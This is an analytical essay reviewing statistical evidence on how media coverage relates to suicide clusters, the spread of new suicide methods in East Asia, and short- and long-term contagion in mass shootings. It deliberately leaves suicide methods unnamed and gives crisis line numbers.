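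No trial is likely to show an effect on deaths. Even in April 2017, the month with the highest rate in Bridge and colleagues' data, the American suicide rate at ages 10 to 17 was 0.57 per 100,000. Researchers would have to follow about 175,000 young people for a month at that rate to expect a single death. Far more people have suicidal thoughts than take their own lives, so a small fall in average scores for such thoughts might mean many deaths prevented or very few.

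The most striking evidence on deaths concerns a song that the American rapper Logic released in April 2017. Its title was the telephone number of the national crisis line. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues note that the line then had the second-highest call volume in its history, with calls about 33% above the same period of 2016. That comparison doesn't account for any growth in calls that was already under way. *Is the narrative the message?* summarises a 2021 *BMJ* study that linked the song to a large increase in calls and to fewer suicides when people discussed it most on social media.

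The increase in calls is a plausible explanation for the fall in deaths, and the research on *13 Reasons Why* never had a comparable explanation for its findings. But nobody knows whether the callers would otherwise have died, or whether the people who heard the song were the ones at risk. Doubts about the time-series evidence that the series did harm apply nearly as much to the time-series evidence that the song helped.

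The evidence that protective stories prevent suicides, known as the Papageno effect, is generally weaker than the evidence that harmful stories increase them. It comes from a few population studies, while the main analysis of celebrity suicide stories pooled 14 studies. Niederkrotenthaler also worked on much of the research on both effects, so there is less independent confirmation than the number of papers suggests. The evidence that protective stories reduce suicidal thoughts includes randomised trials, which are better evidence of cause than before-and-after counts of deaths.

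This should change how we read Bostrom's category. People can also copy a man who gets through a terrible night and phones a friend, so he is a template too. The danger must lie in what the person in the example does and what seems to come of it. Bostrom's phrase "bad role models" is closer to this than "template" is. The song also shows that examples and instructions can be protective together, since it gave listeners both a number to call and a reason to call it. We can't tell from the fall in suicides which of the two mattered.

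Stories that protect readers may be scarce. In *Young adult perspectives on media content related to suicide in South India* (2026), researchers showed young adults specially written articles about people who had recovered from suicidal thoughts. One man said he had never seen even a small paragraph like that in a newspaper.

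## The spread of particular suicide methods

The estimates for Robin Williams's death and *13 Reasons Why* depended heavily on forecasts of how many suicides would have happened anyway. A method that almost nobody in a place has used before avoids most of this difficulty, because the expected number is close to zero. If deaths by that method appear soon after newspapers first describe it, neither the season nor a slow trend is a likely cause, and researchers can date the method's arrival in each town or country. (Naming the methods would add nothing to the argument and could do harm. Anyone struggling with suicidal thoughts can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland, at any hour.)

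An international comparison cited in *The leading methods of suicide in Taiwan, 2002-2008* found that the mix of suicide methods in a country typically changes very slowly.

Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues excluded 19 reports on emerging methods from their 2020 meta-analysis, defining these as methods that accounted for less than 5% of suicides before the coverage began. Such studies also tend to follow deaths for longer than two months. Excluding them was reasonable, because a method that goes from one death a year to several hundred would dominate any average. But the ratio of 1.30 for the reported method therefore applies only to familiar methods, and the pooled evidence omits the cases in which publicity is easiest to identify as the source.

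### Hong Kong and Taiwan from 1998

Before November 1998, Hong Kong had no recorded suicides by one particular method and no newspaper reports about it. That month, the press covered a woman's suicide by this method widely and graphically. According to Pirkis, a search of six newspapers for 1998 and 1999 found 56 suicides by the same method after hers, 22 of them in the first nine weeks.

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2014) compared official death records across East and Southeast Asia and found 170 such deaths in Hong Kong in the same two years, of which newspapers had reported only about a third. The early cluster in the newspaper figures may partly reflect editors losing interest, rather than a burst of imitation that soon faded. If nearly all the deaths recorded for 1998 came after the first report, there were about four a week at the end of that year, three a week in 1999 and six a week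 in 2003.

| Year | Hong Kong: deaths (share of all suicides) | Taiwan: deaths (share of all suicides) |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 1 (0.1%) | 15 (0.6%) |
| 1998 | 21 (2.2%) | 32 (1.1%) |
| 1999 | 149 (15.1%) | 68 (2.3%) |
| 2000 | 179 (17.9%) | 88 (2.8%) |
| 2001 | 257 (24.2%) | 259 (7.2%) |
| 2002 | 277 (24.4%) | 773 (19.5%) |
| 2003 | 325 (25.6%) | 660 (16.4%) |
| 2006 | 165 (16.9%) | 1,576 (31.2%) |
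| 2011 | 101 (13.4%) | 957 (24.1%) |

The counts include some deaths by related methods, because the international coding system has no separate code for the new method. In 2010 the new method made up 99% of deaths in the category in Hong Kong and 85% in Taiwan.

Chang and colleagues date the start of the rise to 1999 in Hong Kong, 2001 in Taiwan, 2003 in Japan and 2008 in South Korea. Singapore may have followed Hong Kong in 2000, but its numbers were very small. Hong Kong and Taiwan share a written language, so people in one can read the other's newspapers, whereas Japan and South Korea would have needed their own coverage. Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand, which also use other languages, had no marked rise, although their records are poorer.

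Economic trouble is a weaker explanation for this sequence. The Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998 came just before the Hong Kong deaths, but it also hit Japan and South Korea, where the method remained uncommon for years. A recession could raise suicides in general, but it wouldn't explain why deaths by one method rose from one to 149 in two years. The researchers also found no sign that the means had quickly become easier to obtain.

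The location of the deaths in Taiwan also suggests that the media spread the method. Chang, Gunnell and colleagues (2010) mapped the deaths across the island's 358 townships and found no single place of origin. A method passed on by word of mouth should spread outwards from one place, but this one appeared in several urban areas in the early years. The first person known to have died this way in Taiwan had reportedly read about the method on a Hong Kong newspaper's website, and a study of survivors in Hong Kong found that nearly all had learned of it from a newspaper. These reports about individuals are better evidence than a rise in a national total because they connect particular people to the coverage.

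Men aged 25 to 44 had the highest rates in both places. But the method spread through both sexes and all age groups at similar speeds, so there is little sign that people copied only people like themselves.

South Korea's figures are harder to interpret. Pirkis describes a study of the year after a celebrity's death in September 2008, in which suicides by his method rose by 704% and suicides by all other methods rose by 38.4%. His method had made up only 0.85% of suicides beforehand, so other methods accounted for about six times as many of the extra deaths. Another celebrity died by a different method that October, and weekly suicides rose by 62% over the next three weeks, so the researchers could not have isolated the effect of the September death on the total.

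### Japan in 2008 and online descriptions

Japan had two of these epidemics. The method from Hong Kong arrived first, and the annual count in the category that includes it rose from 1,556 in 2002 to 3,662 in 2003. A second method began to spread in January 2008 and was nationwide by April. Morii, Miyagatani and colleagues (2010) count 208 deaths between 27 March and 15 June, two to three a day. They report that people blamed descriptions on message boards, and that the National Police Agency told internet providers to remove harmful information.

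National statistics put both methods in one category. Suicides in that category rose from 3,131 in 2007 to 4,432 in 2008, an increase of 36% among men and 75% among women. Some of this may have been a further rise in the older method. The count was almost the same in 2009, at 4,454, so the police instruction did not bring a quick return to the earlier level. We can't tell from these data whether the instruction helped, because they don't separate the two methods.

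The timing makes the message boards a plausible source, but Morii and colleagues do not report how many of those who died had read them. Newspapers and television may also have spread the idea to people who never visited the boards. An earlier Japanese study, Hagihara, Tarumi and Abe's *Media suicide-reports, Internet use and the occurrence of suicides* (2007), found that both newspaper articles and internet use predicted suicides among men between 1987 and 2005. However, internet use grew enormously over those years for reasons unrelated to suicide, and Hagihara and colleagues call their study preliminary.

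Evidence about individuals is more useful. Chang and colleagues (2014) cite a study in England in which more than a third of the people who died by the Hong Kong method had found information about it on the internet. This shows one way the method spread, though some of them might have died by another method if they had not found that information.

In Germany, suicide rates fell from 1991 to 2006 and then began to rise. *Has information on suicide methods provided via the Internet* (Paul, Mergl and Hegerl, 2017) compared deaths by newly emerging methods with the number of Google searches for them. A correlation between the two is hard to interpret, because people search for a method after hearing of a death as well as before an attempt. The data also end in 2015, and what people can find online has changed a great deal since then.

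*Suicide epidemics* (Thomas, Chang and Gunnell, 2011) compared the rise of a new suicide method in Taiwan with two earlier rises in England and Wales. In England and Wales, deaths among men by the new method grew by about 11% a year from 1919 to 1935, before most people had television, and by 7% a year from 1975 to 1992, when almost everyone did. These earlier epidemics therefore don't show that each new medium speeds up the spread of a method. Taiwan's growth of 40% a year was much faster, which fits the idea that the internet contributed, but the method, the country and the newspapers also differed.

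### The manual of 1991

A best-selling American book published in 1991 recommended particular suicide methods to people with terminal illnesses. It offered instructions more than an example, so studying its effects is different from studying the effects of a report of one person's death.

Marzuk, Tardiff and colleagues (1993) compared suicides in New York City in the year after publication with earlier ones. Deaths by one of the recommended methods rose substantially, but deaths by other methods and the overall suicide rate did not change significantly. Their 1994 national study compared 1991 with 1990. Deaths by that same method rose 31%, from 334 to 437, and deaths by the other recommended method rose 5%, from 3,143 to 3,314. The total number of suicides did not change, nor did the number by any other method.

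The first increase is too large to be chance, since two yearly counts of that size would typically differ by about 28 by chance alone. The second is near the limit of what chance could produce. However, a single earlier year cannot show whether there was already a trend. The national study rightly says that its data support the view that the book influenced the choice of method but do not prove it.

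The unchanged total can't show that people merely switched methods. The two increases add up to 274 deaths in a country that then had about 30,000 suicides a year. The difference between two yearly totals of that size would vary by about 250 by chance alone, so all 274 could have been additional deaths without producing a clear rise in the total.

### Did the new methods replace others?

Researchers call switching between methods "substitution." If substitution were complete, deaths by other methods would fall by as much as deaths by the new method rose, so the new method would not change the total. If there were no substitution, deaths by other methods would continue as before.

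Thomas and colleagues give the figures needed for a first test. The table shows how much each suicide rate changed, per 100,000 people, between the first and last year of each epidemic.

| Epidemic | New method | All other methods | All suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 1919–1935, men | +7.4 | −0.9 | +6.5 |
| England and Wales, 1919–1935, women | +3.6 | +0.5 | +4.1 |
| England and Wales, 1975–1992, men | +3.7 | −0.9 | +2.8 |
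| England and Wales, 1975–1992, women | +0.4 | −3.9 | −3.5 |
| Taiwan, 1999–2006, men | +10.9 | +3.1 | +14.0 |
| Taiwan, 1999–2006, women | +3.7 | +1.3 | +5.0 |

If people had only switched methods, the first two numbers in each row would cancel out, and they don't in any of the six rows. Among men in England and Wales, the fall in deaths by other methods offset about an eighth of the increase in deaths by the new method in the first epidemic and a quarter in the second. Women's suicides fell overall between 1975 and 1992, but deaths by other methods fell ten times as much as deaths by the new method rose, so most of the fall in deaths by other methods must have had a cause other than switching.

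This test assumes that deaths by other methods would otherwise have stayed level. That is doubtful in Taiwan, where suicides had been rising since about 1992 and the overall trend did not change when the new method appeared. Either the method added deaths just as the earlier rise was ending, or the earlier rise continued and people switched to the new method. Thomas and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because the rapid rise in deaths by other methods ended in 1997, two years before the epidemic began. But the 95% interval for that date is 1995 to 2005 for men and 1996 to 1999 for women, which does not settle which change came first.

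Comparing Taiwan's cities with its countryside avoids much of this problem, since a national trend should affect both. Between 1999–2001 and 2005–2007, the male suicide rate in the most urban townships rose by 10.2 per 100,000, and the new method accounted for 10.1 of that. In the most rural townships, where fewer people took up the method, the overall rate rose by 6.4 and the rate for the new method rose by 6.6. Deaths by other methods hardly changed in either place. If people had mainly been switching from other methods, deaths by those methods should have fallen most in the cities.

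The figures for women in the most urban and most rural townships show the same pattern, but the figures for the townships in between fit it less well. Among women in the second most rural group, for example, deaths by the new method rose by 2.3 per 100,000 while the total suicide rate did not change. A recession that hit cities harder could also explain some of the difference, but only if it raised suicides by one method without affecting the others. I think Taiwan is the best evidence that a new method can increase the total number of suicides.

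The evidence from Hong Kong suggests more switching between methods, at least at first. Based on the shares in official records, yearly deaths by the new method rose by 236 between 1998 and 2001, while deaths by other methods fell by roughly 130. Switching could therefore account for more than half of the increase, though deaths by other methods may already have been falling from a peak during the financial crisis.

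Thomas and colleagues attribute the rise in Hong Kong's suicide rate, from 12 per 100,000 before the first case to 18.6 in 2003, to the coverage. The new method accounted for a quarter of the 2003 rate, or about 4.7 points of the 6.6-point increase, so something else must explain the rest. The singer and actor Leslie Cheung died by a different method in April 2003, and Pirkis reports that suicides rose significantly afterwards.

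The evidence for switching is stronger in Japan. Chang and colleagues (2014) found that as the first new method spread among men, deaths by other methods fell, although the overall rate rose among women. In 2008, deaths in the combined category grew by 1,301, while the national total appears to have fallen by several hundred. However, the 208 deaths counted that spring were only about 3% of the suicides expected in Japan over 81 days, so the national total is weak evidence of whether they were additional.

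The largest figure in this literature comes from Chang and colleagues (2014), who estimate that by 2011 the method from Hong Kong had caused 49,738 more deaths across five places than if its use had stayed at the earlier level. This figure counts deaths by the method, so the number of additional suicides must be lower if anyone switched from another method. About two-thirds of the deaths were in Japan, where switching was probably common and where the figures from 2008 include the second method.

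Researchers have also tested for substitution when a method becomes less common, and found that people who can't use one method often do not die by another. A study in Taiwan found that deaths by one method fell markedly between 1983 and 1993 without a compensating rise in any other. In England and Wales, removing a common means of suicide from homes saved lives overall, though increases in another method among women and younger men offset part of the gain.

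### Why lethality matters

Total deaths can rise even if nobody makes an attempt who would not have made one anyway. Suppose that 1,000 people attempt suicide in a year by methods that kill 5% of those who use them, so that 50 die. If 100 of them switch to a method that kills half, 45 of the other 900 die and so do 50 of the 100, which makes 95 deaths. The number of attempts is the same, but deaths have nearly doubled. (These percentages are invented and don't describe any real method.)

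Publicity about a new method could increase suicide deaths without increasing attempts, if people switched to it from methods they would have survived. Deaths by the new method and total deaths would rise, with no matching fall in deaths by other methods. The same pattern could appear if publicity persuaded more people to attempt suicide. The Taiwanese deaths could be additional for either reason, and researchers can't tell which from death records alone.

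Hospital records can help because they include survivors. Thomas and colleagues describe a hospital in northern Sri Lanka that treated nobody for one form of self-harm in 1980. After local media widely reported the deaths of two schoolgirls, it treated 23 cases in 1981, 46 in 1982 and 103 in 1983. More people were clearly using the method, but researchers would also need the hospital's count of attempts by every other method to learn whether more people were attempting suicide.

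## Do mass shootings trigger further shootings within weeks?

Mass shootings are too rare to study with the monthly comparisons that work for suicide, so researchers test whether the dates of individual attacks cluster more than they would by chance.

General contagion is a short-lived rise in the chance of any similar event after one event. The next attacker need not model himself on the last one, or even know much about him. Imitation of a particular attacker often comes years later, so counting shootings over the following two weeks would miss it.

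Mass shootings can fall close together by chance, so clusters alone are weak evidence of contagion. In January 2023 a gunman attacked a dance hall in Monterey Park, California, and two days later another gunman attacked two farms in Half Moon Bay, a few hundred miles away. The Trace, a news outlet that covers gun violence, found no clear evidence that the first attack inspired the second. Diouane and Silver (2026), in *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States*, count 123 public mass shootings from 2000 to September 2024, or about five a year. If the dates were random, about three of those shootings would be followed by another within two days, and about 20 would be followed by another within two weeks.

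### The self-excitation model

Seismologists have long had a similar problem, because one earthquake raises the chance of another for a while. They use self-excitation models, in which every event adds something to the expected number of later events and the addition fades with time. Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, were the first to apply such a model to mass killings. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

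expected events on day t = B(t) + N × Σ [e^(−(d − 1)/T) − e^(−d/T)]

The sum runs over all earlier events, and d is the number of days since each one.

B(t) is the baseline, the number of events expected on day t without contagion. Towers and colleagues estimated it with a running mean of the data, so that it followed slow changes in the rate. They also adjusted it for calendar patterns in the data, since mass killings were more common on Saturdays and school shootings on weekdays and from September to April.

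N is the average number of further events that one event directly incites. An N of 0.30 means that ten events directly incite three more on average.

T is the average delay, in days, between an event and the ones it incites. If T is 13 days, 37% of the incited events are still to come on day 13. The expression in square brackets is the share of an event's influence that falls on a given day, and these shares add up to 1.

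Towers and colleagues looked for the values of N and T that made the actual dates most probable, then tested whether this model fitted significantly better than the baseline alone. Their main data were a *USA Today* list of 232 American incidents from 2006 to 2013 in which someone killed at least four other people by any means. They also used two lists from the gun-control group Brady Campaign, one of school shootings and one of incidents in which at least three people were shot.

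| Sample | Events | N (95% interval) | T in days (95% interval) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass killings with firearms | 176 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.56) | 13.2 (4.3 to 46.8) | 0.002 |
| Mass killings by other means | 56 | 0.23 (0.04 to 0.64) | 11.9 (3.2 to 89.5) | 0.037 |
| School shootings | 188 | 0.22 (0.10 to 0.42) | 12.9 (5.4 to 53.3) | under 0.001 |
| Mass shootings with three or fewer killed | 373 | 0.28 (0.00 to 0.62) | 38 (0 to 90) | 0.18 |

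The 13-day figure cited in most accounts of this study is a rough estimate. For mass killings with firearms, the average delay could be less than one week or more than six weeks.

The bottom row doesn't show that shootings with three or fewer deaths are less contagious than mass killings. Towers and colleagues found no significant contagion among these smaller shootings, and suggest that they are so common that each one causes less of a sensation. But the estimate of 0.28 is almost the same as the estimate for mass killings, and its interval includes both no contagion and twice as much as mass killings showed.

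### What one event adds

The 176 mass killings with firearms occurred about 16.6 days apart on average, a rate of 0.060 a day or 0.84 a fortnight. The paper gives 12.5 days, but that is the average gap for all 232 mass killings, including those without firearms.

The model adds 0.30 × (1 − e^(−1/13.2)), or about 0.022, expected events on the first day after a killing and 0.008 on the fourteenth. Over the full two weeks it adds 0.30 × (1 − e^(−14/13.2)), or about 0.20. This raises the expected number from 0.84 to about 1.04, and the chance of at least one more killing with firearms in those two weeks from about 57% to 65%.

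The addition would be 0.08 with N at one end of its interval and 0.37 with N at the other. If we include killings by other means, the average fortnight has 1.1 events and one killing adds 0.18.

An effect of this size would matter, but people following the news would not notice it, because most fortnights would contain a mass killing even without the effect, and most killings that come soon after another would have happened regardless.

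### What "20 to 30 percent" means

Towers told The Trace that contagion might account for some of the attacks, and that her team's analysis put the share at 20% to 30%. This share corresponds to N, the average number of further attacks that each attack incites. If N is 0.30, then over a long period about 30% of attacks must have been incited by an earlier one.

Good Morning America instead reported that the probability of a mass killing or school shooting rose by 20% to 30% for an average of 13 days. That is a different claim, although the figures are close. Adding 0.20 mass killings to the expected 0.84 is a 23% rise, and the same calculation for school shootings gives 33%. The figures are similar only because the average gap between events is about two weeks. If mass killings were ten times rarer and N were still 0.30, one mass killing would more than triple the expected number for the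 next two weeks.

Both percentages are model estimates, made without investigating whether any attacker had been following the news of an earlier killing. The model attributes every event to either the baseline or the contagion term. If something else makes killings cluster over a week or two, too quickly for the running mean to follow, the model will count that clustering as contagion. Towers and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis tests for a pattern in time "by whatever means", and that flaws in privately compiled lists might have produced it.

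They also found that killings close together in time were no closer together on the map. That is what one would expect if national news spread the contagion, but also if there were no contagion. (Whether coverage is the cause is a separate question, which economists have approached through natural disasters that push shootings off the news.)

News coverage does not easily explain the result in this sample. According to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation (2021), the criminologist Grant Duwe counted 845 mass shootings with at least four deaths in the United States from 1976 to 2018, and only 158 of them were public. Most of the others were killings within families or during other crimes, which rarely get much national attention. The model nevertheless uses the same N, the average number of further killings incited, for every killing. If only public shootings could incite others, each would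 have to incite about 1.6 further killings to produce an overall average of 0.30. An effect that large should be easy to find in a list of public shootings, unless nearly all of the incited killings were not public.

### The later studies

Two later papers also reported contagion. *Social media appears to affect the timing, location, and severity* (Garcia-Bernardo, Qi and colleagues, 2017; first circulated in 2015) estimated that one attack multiplies the rate of further attacks by between three and ten, especially in the next ten days. *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes* (Boyd and Molyneux, 2021) estimated from the data how contagion fades, instead of assuming an exponential curve as Towers had, and found even more contagion than she did.

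Other researchers disagreed. Lankford and Tomek, in *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013*, re-examined the same 232 killings and found no sign of short-term contagion. The engineer Douglas King and the computer scientist Sheldon Jacobson got a mostly negative result from a longer version of the list, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Mass killings happen randomly, yet rate has remained steady, study finds*. In 2021, the criminologist James Alan Fox and four colleagues looked only at public shootings and found no contagion.

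According to Diouane and Silver's summary, Hornberger, King and Jacobson (2025) found no prominent effect among public mass killings but some evidence of a subtle one in *Temporal analysis of the clustering and hypothesized social contagion*. In a January 2026 paper, Diouane and Silver examined whether an attacker's survival or death affects what happens to the next attacker.

| Study | Events | Test | Result |
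|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues | Two lists of school shootings, 1990–2014 and 2013–2014; *USA Today* mass killings, 2006–2015 | Self-excitation model with no assumed curve, against random dates at a constant rate | Rate 3 to 10 times higher after an attack |
| King and Jacobson, 2017 | 323 killings of four or more people, 2006–2016 | Does the time since the last event help to predict the next? | No within any type of killing; some sign of it with all types together |
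| Lankford and Tomek | 232 killings of four or more people, 2006–2013 | Comparison with 500 sets of random dates | No short-term contagion |
| Fox and colleagues, 2021 | Public mass shootings since 2000 | Joint model of shootings and news coverage | No short-term contagion; strong self-excitation unlikely |
| Boyd and Molyneux | Four lists, from 92 to 2,669 shootings | Self-excitation model with no assumed curve and a constant baseline | N from 0.46 to 0.90 |
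| Hornberger and colleagues | Public mass killings | Comparison with random events at a constant rate | No prominent effect; some evidence of a subtle one |
| Diouane and Silver | 200 public shootings with four or more killed, 1966–2024 | Self-excitation model with two types of event | Attacks that the attacker survived seem to incite attacks in which he dies |

Counting the positive and negative results would be a poor way to answer this question, because the studies define mass shootings differently, make different assumptions about what would have happened without contagion, and vary greatly in their ability to detect it.

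### A null result with little power

In their main test, Lankford and Tomek generated 500 sets of 232 random dates and compared them with the real dates of the killings. One measure was how many killings came within 14 days of the one before.

But contagion of the size Towers reported would barely change the share of killings that come within 14 days of the previous one. Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez (2018) simulated killings with and without contagion in a reply, *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings*. The share was 69% with random dates and 71% with contagion. Contagion produces more very short gaps but, because the total number of killings is the same, fewer gaps of a week or two, and the two changes nearly cancel out by day 14.

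The actual share was 71%, but this doesn't vindicate Towers, because a share based on 232 killings varies by about three percentage points by chance. To detect a two-point difference reliably, researchers would need more than 4,000 killings, which would take well over a century to accumulate at the rate in the data. This test couldn't have found the effect, so its failure to do so is almost no evidence against contagion. Lankford and Tomek also compared killings that attracted different amounts of public attention and again found no contagion. The reply doesn't address that test.

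Towers's team argued that a method should use the exact length of every gap between killings. When they did this, a contagion model fitted better than a model of random dates, mainly because more killings than expected occurred in the first few days after another killing. The contagion model scored 260.8 on the Akaike information criterion, on which lower is better, and the random model scored 272.3. But the contagion model also let the baseline rate change over time, while the random model kept it constant, so part of the improvement could have come from the baseline.

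The team also tested both models on 102 killings from 2014 to October 2017 that neither had been fitted to. The contagion model again fit better, by a similar margin. This is a stronger test than refitting old data, though the team was checking its own hypothesis. The cruder measures point slightly against contagion. Only 62% of the new killings came within 14 days of the last one, fewer than either model predicted, and the gaps between killings varied a little less than gaps between random dates would. The case for contagion in the new data therefore depends on the first few days after each killing.

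King and Jacobson's result partly agrees with Towers's. When they analyzed all 323 killings together, the time since the last event helped predict the time of the next, though it did not when they separated the killings by type or by method. Diouane and Silver list the study, along with Lankford and Tomek's, as a failure to replicate Towers on the same data, but King and Jacobson's data cover nearly three more years.

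Those two findings are hard to reconcile at face value. If several types of killing each occur at random and independently of one another, the combined list is random too. So either killings of one type affect the timing of another, or there was dependence within the types that the smaller samples couldn't reveal, or some outside influence acts on all the types at once. King and Jacobson's advice to concentrate on responding to attacks, because nobody can predict them, is sensible in all three cases, since even on Towers's estimate the chance of another killing in a given fortnight rises only from 57% to 65%.

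### Baselines that can't move

Studies can also find contagion that isn't there. Suppose a country has five shootings a year for a decade and then 15 a year for the next decade, for reasons unrelated to imitation. Most of the shootings across the two decades will be close in time to other shootings. A model that assumes a constant baseline rate will attribute the increase to contagion, because it has no other way to account for it.

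Boyd and Molyneux acknowledge that their model has a constant baseline. They fitted it to four lists, and the results differed greatly. The last column of this table compares the number of events that the model attributes to one shooting in the 14 days after it with the average number per 14 days on the same list.

| List | Definition | Events | N | Part of N within 14 days | Rise over an average fortnight |
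|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brady Campaign, 2005–2013 | 3 or more shot | 477 | 0.90 | 0.20 | about 9% |
| Stanford, 1999–2016 | 3 or more shot | 262 | 0.72 | 0.43 | about 75% |
| Gun Violence Archive, 2012–2020 | 4 or more shot | 2,669 | 0.66 | 0.59 | about 5% |
| *Mother Jones*, 1999–2020 | 3 or more killed, strict criteria | 92 | 0.46 | 0.01 | about 7% |

For the Brady list, the model attributes 90% of all shootings to earlier shootings and places most of the contagion after the first two weeks. Boyd and Molyneux think that Towers underestimated contagion because an exponential curve fades too quickly to pick up late effects. A changing baseline would explain the apparent late effects at least as well. On the *Mother Jones* list, 40% of the shootings took place in the last five of 21 years, and nearly all the supposed contagion took more than two weeks. In Boyd and Molyneux's own checks,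 the model also fitted this list worst.

The Gun Violence Archive records so many shootings that an N of 0.66 is a rise of only about 5% over a fortnight. Because its definition includes gang violence, it also mixes shootings that make national news with many that don't. Towers and colleagues had found that shootings of this general kind are much more common at weekends. If the baseline doesn't account for this, two unrelated shootings on the same Saturday night look as if one triggered the other.

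Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues have the same problem with school shootings. They compared their results with random dates at a constant rate, but, as Fox told The Trace, school shootings only happen when schools are open. Because a year's shootings are confined to school terms, they cluster even if each is independent of the rest. Towers's baseline allowed for this, and her estimate is much smaller. In her model, the rate on the day after a school shooting is about 50% above average, compared with 200% above average for a threefold increase.

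Their paper also measured how irregular the gaps between attacks were, on a scale where 0 means as irregular as random dates and 1 means extremely bunched. The school shootings scored 0.155 and 0.122. The *USA Today* killings, on an updated version of the list Towers used, scored 0.004. This suggests the timing of mass killings was almost perfectly random, but the measure, like Lankford and Tomek's test, would probably miss an effect of the size Towers reported.

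They also found that the chance of a school shooting in the next week doubled as tweets about school shootings rose from 10 to 50 per million. People tweet about school shootings mostly after one happens, so this result may reflect the same bunching in time, measured with tweets instead of dates.

Slow changes in the rate are a weaker objection to Towers's result for mass killings, because her baseline could vary over time and King and Jacobson found that mass killings occurred at a steady rate from 2006 to 2016. An explanation other than contagion would need a cause that comes and goes within weeks, and nobody has identified one.

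### Public shootings

The evidence for short-term contagion is weakest for public mass shootings, the attacks most people have in mind when they ask about contagion. These shootings also get by far the most publicity, so if publicity spreads mass shootings, the effect should be strongest among them.

Fox's team modelled shootings and news coverage together. They found that coverage surged after public shootings, especially in the first three days, but the coverage wasn't followed by more shootings. Hornberger and colleagues found at most a subtle effect. Of Boyd and Molyneux's four lists, the *Mother Jones* list comes closest to covering public shootings of this kind. On that list, a shooting added only about 0.01 events in the following two weeks.

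Diouane and Silver say they are not testing whether public shootings are contagious. They do estimate that each attack whose perpetrator survives the scene incites 0.34 attacks (0.09 to 0.81) in which the perpetrator dies there, after an average of 20 days. But they think an attack takes so much preparation that news from last week is unlikely to cause one, whereas an attacker may take only minutes or seconds to decide whether to survive.

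That is a reasonable distinction, but their model can't isolate the decision. It estimates how many attacks of each type an earlier attack triggers, so it has to treat an attack that would have happened anyway, but with a different ending, as a new event. It also assumes that an attack can increase the number of later attacks but never reduce it. Every estimate and the lower bound of every interval are therefore above zero, even if there is no effect.

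The estimates are also unstable. The model uses a constant baseline across 58 years, and it failed the paper's own check for attacks in which the perpetrator died. When Diouane and Silver split the data at 2000, the estimate for the later period fell to 0.25 and the average delay fell to about four days. The baseline printed for the earlier period would by itself produce about 110 attacks in which the perpetrator died, but the data contain only 41, so the calculation or the table probably contains an error.

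### How large an effect the null results exclude

Because public shootings are rare, a given value of N, the average number of further shootings each one incites, is easier to detect. There are about five a year, or 0.19 in an average fortnight. If each incited an average of 0.30 others on Towers's timescale, 0.20 of those would occur in the next fortnight, roughly doubling the rate.

A rough calculation shows how large N must be for researchers to detect it. If 123 public shootings fell on random dates, about 23 pairs would be less than 14 days apart, give or take five. An N of 0.30 would add at least 24 pairs, which would be easy to detect. An N of about 0.17 would add about 14, near the limit of what a study of this size could reliably detect. An N of 0.05 would add about four, too few to distinguish from chance.

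This agrees with Fox's conclusion that strong self-excitation is unlikely. Public shootings probably don't incite further public shootings at the rate of 0.30 often quoted from Towers's study of all mass killings, though they may still incite some. The limit is looser if the delay is longer than two weeks, because the extra events would be more spread out and could be counted as part of a moving baseline.

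For mass killings of all kinds, the null results rule out much less. Lankford and Tomek's test can't rule out even the effect it was meant to check, and King and Jacobson's combined data somewhat favour contagion. An N between 0.1 and 0.3 is still possible for these killings, though the evidence for it comes mainly from one team's analysis of one list.

Researchers would need data on about 1,400 public shootings to detect an N of 0.05. At the recent rate, that many shootings would take nearly three centuries to occur.

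## Attackers who copy earlier attackers years later

The null results for public shootings cover only the weeks after an attack. They provide almost no evidence about specific copying, in which an offender models himself on a particular earlier offender, because this can happen years later.

Towers and colleagues fitted a self-excitation model in which the average delay between an attack and one it prompts is 13 days. At that rate, an attack has about a trillionth of its influence left after a year. Allowing a longer delay would not help much in detecting imitation years later, because the model's baseline changes over time and would absorb an increase that built up over years. If the baseline were held constant, the model could not separate imitation from other causes.

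Even a very large effect could go undetected. Suppose that every public mass shooting eventually inspired one more, and that a fifth of these copies came within a year, evenly spread. The first two weeks after a shooting would then contain, on average, about 0.008 extra shootings, compared with the 0.19 expected anyway.

Preparation alone can last longer than the window. The Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026) found that where it could identify planning, attackers had planned for about ten months on average, though some acted the same day and others prepared for years. Clancy, Oviatt and Stephens, in *Scripting the Terror Contagion Hypothesis*, object to short windows for the same reason.

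### The study of role models

The criminologist Adam Lankford had found no short-term contagion among mass killings. He later looked for copying over longer periods with Jason Silva, in a study published in November 2024. They compiled 205 cases from 1966 to 2022 in which an earlier attacker had influenced a later one (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals an alarming fact about copycat mass shooters*). Each case needed evidence of a clear link, such as a reference in the attacker's writings or posts, or a finding by investigators.

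Nearly 80% of the copies came more than a year after the original, and the average delay was almost eight years. The delay is counted from the original attack, so it can be much longer than the time the copier spent thinking about it. In *Role of Cultural Scripts in Public Mass Killings*, Clancy, Oviatt and Stephens describe an attacker in Crimea in 2018 who dressed like one of the attackers at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999, the year before he was born. The average also depends on which attacks stay famous. If people had copied the Columbine attack at a steady rate until the study period ended in 2022, the average delay for those copies would be more than 11 years, however quickly each person acted after learning of it.

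Lankford and Silva also tested how closely copiers resembled the attackers they copied. They paired the copiers with attackers drawn at random from a list of 857, repeated this 2,000 times, and found that the real pairs of copier and model were more alike than the random ones. Of the real pairs, 98% had the same sex, 68% the same race and 59% the same country, and the most common age gap was zero. Compared with the random pairs, copiers and their models were nearly three times as likely to attack the same type of place and 39% more likely to have the same outcome, whether suicide, death in a confrontation with police, or arrest.

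Nobody can copy a role model's age or race, so those similarities reflect whom people choose to admire rather than imitation. The 98% match on sex is also less striking than it looks, because if 95% of attackers are men, two picked at random will share a sex about 90% of the time.

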